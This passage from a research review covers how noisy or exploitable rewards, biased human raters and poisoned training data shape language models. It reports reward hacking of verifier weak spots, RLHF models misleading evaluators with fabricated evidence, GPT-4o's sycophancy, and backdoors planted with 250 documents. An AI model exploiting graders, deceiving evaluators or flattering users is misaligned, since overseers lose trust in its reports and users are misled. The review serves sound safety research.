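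Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier's false negatives depended on the format of the answer. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. Both methods assume that the error rates don't vary with the question or the answer, and that assumption mattered more than their algebra.

### Does training really tolerate wrong answers?

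Several groups have concluded that RLVR works well despite bad data. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With half the rewards reversed, it failed to learn, as expected when $J = 0$. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and learning should only have been slower.

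Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, came within 5 points of its usual result when they trained it on an answer key that supposedly contained only wrong answers instead of one with correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 random entries from the supposedly wrong key and found that eight were correct.

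The key consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected. Some of these answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, or because the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, to list every valid answer to each problem. They compared the "wrong" answers with these lists, first by rule and then with a GPT-5 judge, and checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand. They removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that were right, which left 12,769 problems.

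They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up wrong answers and another on correct ones. The copy trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on AIME and AMC, two American school math competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the requested box. They found no threshold below which wrong answers did no harm. The loss, averaged over five tests, grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

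The wrong answers also had an effect that didn't show up in single-attempt accuracy. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on them solved fewer problems than before training, by up to 6.1 points. Its answers were also 5% to 24% shorter than those of the model trained with the correct key. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a loop of confirmation. The wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily produce them again. Its average reward was two and a half times as high with the wrong key as with the right one, so it had little incentive to find other ways of solving the problems.

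Youden's index $J$ helps to explain why the corrections failed here. When the key is wrong for a question, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. Once the model gives that matching answer, $J$ for the question is below zero, even if the average over all questions is high. A method that treats every question alike can't reverse the signal for only those questions. Zhu and Kang tested the second method of Cai and colleagues, supplied with the true error rates, and four other improved training algorithms. With half the answers in the key wrong, none of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with a correct key.

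Drawing the wrong answers from the model's own mistakes is a harsh test, since few data sets contain exactly the errors the learner makes. Zhu and Kang therefore also studied human errors in Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. They drew 600 examples at random from BIRD, a widely used Text2SQL data set. One researcher proposed a correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the second agreed. They found that 372 of the examples, or 62%, needed correcting.

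They then trained five models, from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 examples and on the corrected versions. The models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a test set that others had independently corrected. Cai and colleagues' method again gave no consistent improvement, and one model did much worse with it. The comparison between original and corrected examples is probably the best evidence that ordinary human mistakes do damage in RLVR, because the two training sets differ only in the corrections. Still, "destructive" is a strong word for a loss of at most 12.1 points when nearly two thirds of the examples were faulty.

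The test set can also make training look more tolerant of error than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, against 29.1 points from correct ones. Under random rewards $J$ is 0 and the model should learn nothing. One suspected cause is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Most of the gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Other researchers point to details of the training algorithm, or to abilities the model already had that training only brought out.

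### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied errors with a pattern that a model could use, unlike the reversed rewards in Lv and colleagues' study. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and deliberately built faults into the verifier. One version rejected right answers that contained the symbol for a displayed formula. Other versions accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, or any answer that contained a certain word. Before training, the models got about a fifth of the sums right. The table gives the share of 500 new sums that two models solved after training.

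| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain the formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
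| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic rejections by the verifier lowered the Qwen model's score by a few points at most. When the verifier rejected answers containing the formula symbol, the model could learn to leave it out and keep learning as before. When the verifier accepted nearly right answers, almost every answer earned a reward after about 50 steps, so rewards no longer separated better answers from worse ones and learning stalled.

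When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of an otherwise sensible answer. When it was "python", the model began to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output containing an arbitrary number. Both words earned the same reward, but "python" also led the model to a bad way of doing arithmetic.

Suppose that a tenth of the model's answers are in the Python style and hardly any of those are right, while a fifth of its ordinary answers are right. The Python answers earn a reward every time and the ordinary ones a fifth of the time, so training makes the Python style more common. The verifier never rejects a right answer, so $J$ never drops below zero, meaning that right answers always earn at least as much on average as wrong ones. Rad and colleagues' equation would therefore rule out a collapse. But it treats all wrong answers as equally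 likely to earn a reward, and here wrong answers in the Python style always earn one. Once every answer is in that style, they all earn the same reward, so training can't lead the model back to ordinary answers.

To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues measured how answers that contain a phrase compare in real accuracy with other answers to the same question. They call the average difference, in GRPO's normalised units, the phrase's conditional advantage. They then made one three-word phrase at a time the verifier's weak spot and retrained the model, about 60 times in all. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

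| Phrase that the verifier accepts | Share of first answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with bad answers led to collapse. In the first run, the model ended up repeating its instructions and never gave an answer. A rarer phrase, just as strongly associated with bad answers, disappeared before the model came to rely on it. Phrases associated with good answers remained, and learning levelled off early.

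The verifier in the first run accepted only about 13% of wrong answers at the start, so its $J$ was about 0.87. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a $J$ of 0.5 and did little harm. A developer who chose between them by measuring $J$ before training would have picked the verifier that ruined the model.

The same reversal happened in other tests. One verifier accepted nearly right answers only if they erred in one direction, either too high or too low. It made fewer mistakes at the start than the verifier that accepted both, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, which put its false negative rate near 100%. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and learned almost as well as before. OLMo3-7B learned to fool the language detector with repetitive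 English words.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a reward 80% of the time, training was very slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model ignored the trigger and learned almost normally, probably because its ordinary answers were soon right more than half the time and so earned more reward than the trigger. Ordinary answers can never earn more than a trigger that always works.

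The result also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect. But that model was good enough to produce many nearly right answers from the start, and when the verifier accepted those, its accuracy usually collapsed, whereas the untuned models' accuracy had only levelled off. Using a perfect verifier for one step in every ten largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, but Egashira and colleagues had to use it for every second step to prevent the collapse.

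These faults were planted in a simple task. Real verifiers have messier ones, and some are just as easy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language model judge that favored stock opening phrases. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted. But a weakness in a verifier doesn't always lead to this kind of collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports on programming tests that let wrong programs through. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points and left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

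### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Errors matter most when the model can find and reproduce them. Whether it can do so explains most of the conflicts between the experiments.

Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random. The model can't predict from a question whether its reward is reversed, so the reversed rewards don't push it in a consistent direction, and the correct ones outweigh them. The wrong answers that Zhu and Kang used do have a pattern, but each is specific to one question. A model can learn to repeat a mistake on that question and lose some accuracy, but it doesn't learn a trick that works on every question. The word "python" works on every sum, so the model can collect every reward by learning one habit. All three groups trained on rewards that were wrong a large part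 of the time, and the drops ranged from about 4 points for Lv and colleagues' Qwen model to more than 90 for OLMo3-7B with "python".

Random noise sometimes lowers scores more than Rad and colleagues predict. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study had a fixed training budget and a penalty for drifting from the original model, and both mean that a model that learns more slowly ends with a lower score. It also removed GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring that limit recovered about 6 points. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B at 30% and the gains from random rewards remain unexplained.

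The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several of the central results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. Rad and colleagues derived a formula for random errors that gives the outcome from quantities a developer could measure beforehand, but no one has done the same for exploitable errors. Conditional advantage comes closest, but calculating it requires the true score of every answer, and a developer who had those scores wouldn't need the faulty verifier.

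## When does human feedback teach the wrong thing?

The faults of human raters are harder to pin down than those of a verifier that accepts anything containing the word "python", which are obvious once someone looks for them. People tend to be lenient toward answers that sound confident, agree with them or run long, and raters often have only a few minutes to decide. RLHF copies these tendencies into the reward model and then trains the language model to produce the answers that score best, so it may get better at pleasing raters without getting better at the task.

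### Rewards that are wrong in some places

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put this problem into mathematical form. In reinforcement learning an agent moves between states, which are the situations it can be in, and collects a reward in each. Everitt and colleagues split that reward in two. The true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ is what the designers want the agent to get for being in state $s$. The observed reward $\hat{R}(s)$ is what reaches the agent. A corruption function $C_s$, which can differ from state to state, turns one into the other:

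$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" models faulty feedback as a function that converts the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. The function might change nothing in most states but turn a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1 in a few. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. In another, an imagined house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. For a language model, the states with corrupted rewards would be the kinds of answer that raters score too highly.

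This is worse than random noise, which averages out over many visits. The robot receives the maximum reward every time it visits the shower, so each visit only makes it more confident in the wrong value.

A robot is in a house with ten rooms. Its sensor reads 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2, and so on up to 1.0 in room 10. Where should it spend its time?

If the robot knows nothing about the sensor, it has no way to decide. For any house, there could be another in which each room's true reward is 1 minus the original and the sensor fails in just the way that produces the same ten readings. The robot can't tell the two houses apart, so it behaves the same in both, and the more reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the gap between the true reward an agent collects and the true reward it could have collected if it had known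 the facts. They prove that without any assumption about the corruption, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible strategy.

They then make the problem much easier by assuming the designers know that the sensor fails in at most two rooms, the robot can reach any room and stay there, and at least half the rooms are truly worth 0.5 or more. An ordinary reinforcement learner goes to room 10. But the two faulty readings might be those in rooms 1 and 10, whose true rewards are 1.0 and 0.1 respectively. The robot would then earn 0.1 per step instead of 1.0, and that regret of 0.9 is the worst possible in this house.

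Everitt and colleagues show that a cleverer robot, which treats the reading as evidence about the true reward instead of as something to collect, can do just as badly. It still has to settle on some room, and for any room it picks, there is a possible house with the same ten readings and at most two faults in which that room is the worst.

### Cross-checking, and not trying too hard

The robot learns about a room only by standing in it, so it never gets evidence that a room's reward reads too high. One remedy is to let it learn about a room from other rooms, for example by asking a person in the kitchen what showering is worth. If at most two rooms corrupt the reports the robot hears, five reports about room 10 from five different rooms are enough to determine that room's true reward, since at least three are correct and therefore agree. A single report is enough if it comes from a room the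 designers have made sure is not corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that, with at most $q$ corrupt states, an agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues requires errors in the feedback to come from the room the robot is in. The errors that matter most in human feedback don't depend on the room. A supervisor who overrates confident answers does so in every room, so asking from five rooms gives the same wrong answer each time. Everitt and colleagues accept that this kind of error probably needs different assumptions.

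The other remedy, quantilisation, requires no extra information. The agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going for the highest. With a threshold of 0.55, the robot picks one of the five rooms with observed rewards between 0.6 and 1.0. In the bad house, these rooms are truly worth 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so it earns 0.62 on average instead of 0.1. But in a house where the sensor works, it earns 0.8 on average instead of 1.0.

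For a house with $|S|$ rooms, the best threshold keeps the average regret below

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. The formula relies on the same generous assumptions as before, especially that good states are common.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, four squares had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. After a million steps, a standard learning method had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.01, because it had settled on the corrupt square. The quantilising agent had the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, so someone who saw only the observed rewards could not have told the two agents apart. With only one good square instead of four, the quantilising agent's true reward fell to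 between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold.

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model has a similar effect, since it also limits how strongly the system optimizes for the score.

### Training on human approval

To test whether models learn to please raters at the expense of being right, an experimenter needs tasks with known answers and raters who don't know those answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set up two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then.

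In the reading task, the model read a long passage, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Then 35 paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. They earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one.

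In the programming task, the model wrote short programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the programs on their own test cases. There were too few human ratings to build a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest official tests, out of an average of 34. This rule was meant to imitate the students, who had relied on two or three simple tests in a pilot. It matched the students' verdicts about as well as they matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

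Each evaluation covered 250 questions, with answers from before and after training, and the evaluators didn't know which was which.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
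| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Evaluators of the model trained on judgements of arguments were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

The evaluators' written comments help explain this. Before training, the model often argued badly for its wrong answers, sometimes switching from one option to the other partway through. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. On programming problems, the trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the student evaluators resorted to running tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator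 wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The mistakes were also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators getting worse, depending on the task.

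Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed all the tests, and had evaluators judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the flawed reward. In the reading task, the correct reward did not encourage polished arguments, so evaluators often said they were unsure. This comparison suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger increase in accepted wrong answers.

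The programming task is weaker evidence about human feedback because no human judgement entered the training reward. It is closer to the problem of tests that let wrong programs through, though these programs also fooled people. The evaluators were short of time in both tasks, and the models are now old. A stronger model would be right more often, but its mistakes might also be harder to spot.

Developers can't rely on noticing the problem by reading a few answers, because they can be misled just as other human evaluators can. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly recognised the bad programs written by a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, but theirs did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. They call for giving human evaluators more help, such as critic models that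 point out errors.

### How a slight bias becomes a strong one

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise the research on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people in existing preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues have since worked out that RLHF amplifies such a tendency roughly when, among the answers the model already writes, those that endorse the user's belief get higher scores on average than those that don't.

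A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that raters who see two otherwise equal answers prefer the flattering one 62% of the time. In the reward model's formula, a 62% preference corresponds to a gap of half a point. If training runs until the reward and the drift penalty balance, it changes the probability of each answer $y$ to

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

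where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Say the fine-tuned model flatters in 20% of its answers. With $\beta = 0.25$, the half-point gap multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, and flattery rises to 65% of answers. With $\beta = 0.125$ it rises to 93%. The raters only leaned slightly towards flattery, and the model now does it most of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

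Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as aiming to please users, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

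OpenAI's GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement by itself, including new uses of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user votes sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not claim to have isolated the votes as the cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post on the same episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Votes can reward sycophancy even when users vote sincerely, though users can also manipulate votes on purpose.

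Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' unease because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

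According to OpenAI, the A/B test didn't have the right signals to reveal the problem, and it could hardly have done so. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which of two answers users prefer, and how much they use the product. The update had trained the model to collect thumbs-up votes, so a rise in approval was to be expected whether or not the answers had improved. Relying on the test was the same mistake as asking the worker who wrote a label whether he is sure. The expert testers were the only part of the process that didn't depend on users' approval, and their impressions were the hardest to put into numbers.

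OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let such problems block a release even when A/B results are good.

### Do ratings record stable preferences?

In the cases so far, raters preferred the wrong answers. In others, they may have no settled preference to record.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness. In the original, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. In 87% of the swaps, people explained why they had picked it without mentioning the swap. Wu recruited 50 people online to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. Participants objected to 9% of the 200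 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

The remaining 91% doesn't measure how many labels were wrong, because the swap came after the choice and the original label would have been recorded correctly. Participants also saw only one answer on the page, with nothing to compare it with, and commercial raters usually don't write reasons. Some participants evidently remembered something, since in about a third of the swaps their reasons fitted the answer they had really chosen. In a fifth of the swaps, the reasons fitted the swapped answer, so those people were defending a choice they hadn't made. The other comments, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

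Wu took the study's pairs from a public collection of human comparisons published by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. The participants agreed with the original raters' labels on only 56% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the difficulty. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen an answer they had rejected. Nine corrected this almost every time because they could still read their earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter stated the models' real choice but argued that the other answer was much better, most models gave in, with the median model doing so 91% of the time.

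Wu then measured what unstable labels do to a reward model. The experiment used the same Anthropic collection (about 161,000 pairs), reversed a random share of the labels and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The margin, meaning the average gap between the score of the better answer and the score of the worse one, fell to half when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of new pairs that the smaller model ranked the right way round, fell much less:

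| Labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu presents this as a hidden failure because developers usually monitor accuracy. The theory of random mistakes partly predicts it. Reversing a share $\eta$ of the labels shrinks a small gap between two answers' scores to about $1 - 2\eta$ of its size, so the gap should halve when around 25% of labels are reversed, which lies between Wu's two results. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and shrinking the gap doesn't change that. In RLHF, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the drift penalty, which weakens training but doesn't steer it in a wrong direction.

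Wu also found a more worrying problem with answer length. Even with clean labels, the reward model scored longer answers slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.16 between length and score. Reversing 30% of the labels at random raised the correlation to 0.29. The reversed labels weakened what the model could learn about quality but left its bias toward long answers in place, so random error in the labels produced systematic error in the reward.

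Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% where one answer was clearly better did much less harm. People's choices are presumably also least stable on the close pairs.

In a test closer to real use, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Wu judged the picks using the reward model trained on clean labels, a limitation because that model has faults of its own. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

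### Raters who disagree with themselves

Reversed labels are a simulation, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for instability in real ratings. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before working on better ways to combine them. Political scientists call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In 1964, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many people apparently had no view and gave an answer because the interviewer asked.

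Ghafouri and colleagues used two public data sets in which the same person had rated the same or similar items more than once, from 0 to 100. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. Another gave a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls the maximum harm score of 100, and gave a reworded version of much the same request a 0. Among pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

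They also sorted 44 cases in which one person had given the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. In 25 of them, the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference, as with the greeting. In 14, several reasonable standards conflicted. One rater scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because these cases were chosen for being inconsistent, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

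This instability was not symmetrical in the harm ratings, so it did not average out. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

I would not build much on that number alone, and neither should a developer.

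## How few corrupted documents can change a model?

Someone who plants false examples has a goal and chooses which examples to corrupt, unlike a rater who gives the same reply 10 one day and 100 another. The results on random error assume that nobody makes that choice, so they don't cover planted examples.

### Why chosen errors do more damage

A learner with enough examples can cope with random flips at any rate below one half. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replaced chance with an adversary. Each time their learner asks for an example, it gets a genuine one with probability $1-\eta$, and with probability $\eta$ the adversary supplies one instead. The adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and may hand over any example at all. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$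 unless

$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The limit holds for every algorithm and any number of examples. The theorem assumes that the candidate rules include two that each accept something the other rejects, and that there is also something both accept and something both reject. All the sets of rules that Kearns and Li study contain such a pair. A developer who wants 90% accuracy can tolerate less than 9.1% corrupted examples, and one who wants 99% can tolerate less than 1%. If labels were instead flipped at random, the second developer could still reach 99% with 40% of them wrong by collecting more data.

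A spam filter shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose two candidate rules are left, and they differ only on newsletters and invoices. One rule treats newsletters as spam and invoices as genuine, and the other does the reverse. Whichever rule is true, the kind that is spam makes up 10% of spam, and the other kind makes up 10% of genuine mail. The developer collects 1,100 examples of spam and 1,100 of genuine mail, and an adversary supplies 100 of the examples in each group.

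If newsletters are the spam, the adversary hands over 100 invoices as spam and 100 newsletters as genuine mail. If invoices are the spam, the adversary does the opposite. Either way the developer ends up with this collection:

| Type of email | Labelled spam | Labelled genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious scams | 900 | 0 |
| Personal letters | 0 | 900 |
| Newsletters | 100 | 100 |
| Invoices | 100 | 100 |

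The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of all spam and 10% of all genuine mail. The adversary needed to corrupt one example in eleven, or 9.1%. Ten times as much data would multiply every number in the table by ten, and the learner would still have to guess.

Kearns and Li's adversary chooses the emails as well as their labels, so it can put every error on newsletters and invoices. An adversary who can change only the labels of randomly chosen emails couldn't do this. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) makes the same distinction more generally, calling noise benign if it affects all examples in the same way.

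Small amounts of corruption do only limited harm to average accuracy. Kearns and Li show that, with a large enough sample, the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples has error of at most $\varepsilon$ as long as the corruption rate $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$. The learner needs more data as $\eta$ approaches the most that any learner can tolerate. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that, at a distance $\Delta$ from that limit, the learner needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $d$ is again the flexibility of the set of rules.

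Protecting a model's average accuracy does not protect it against a backdoor, though. The 100 corrupted newsletters were enough because there were only 100 honest ones to offset them. A phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text has almost no honest examples, so a handful of corrupted documents may be all the evidence the learner gets about it.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, and one earlier experiment used 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and the number would grow with larger models.

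Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

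The planted behaviour was low-stakes. The model would write gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the input and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues detected gibberish using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. A rise of 50 is enough for a reader to notice the damage.

With 250 corrupted documents in the training data, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The backdoor worked just as well in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

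This is probably because clean documents don't contain the phrase, so even a large number of them hardly contradicts the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study fit this, showing that perplexity began to climb after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and roughly 100 to 125 in the two largest. The 100-document attacks may have only narrowly failed.

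In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a particular phrase. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but runs trained on the same number of them had about the same success rate. Similar-looking phrases did not trigger the switch.

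### Fine-tuning and further clean training

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a particular phrase was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the phrase, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests, and it scored about as well as a clean one on standard tests.

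Further clean training weakens a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger phrase worked almost every time immediately after the poisoning. Its success rate then fell at a different speed in each of three models, and the model with the fastest initial drop did not end up with the lowest rate. Souly and colleagues decline to draw a general rule from three cases.

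The study tested two fairly simple kinds of backdoor in pretraining, on models of at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the number of corrupted documents needed stays constant for larger models, or for behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. The study also didn't check whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product, and other groups' results on this are inconclusive.

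Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the documents. The defender does have this advantage, but has to find 250 documents among something like 150 million without knowing the trigger phrase, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

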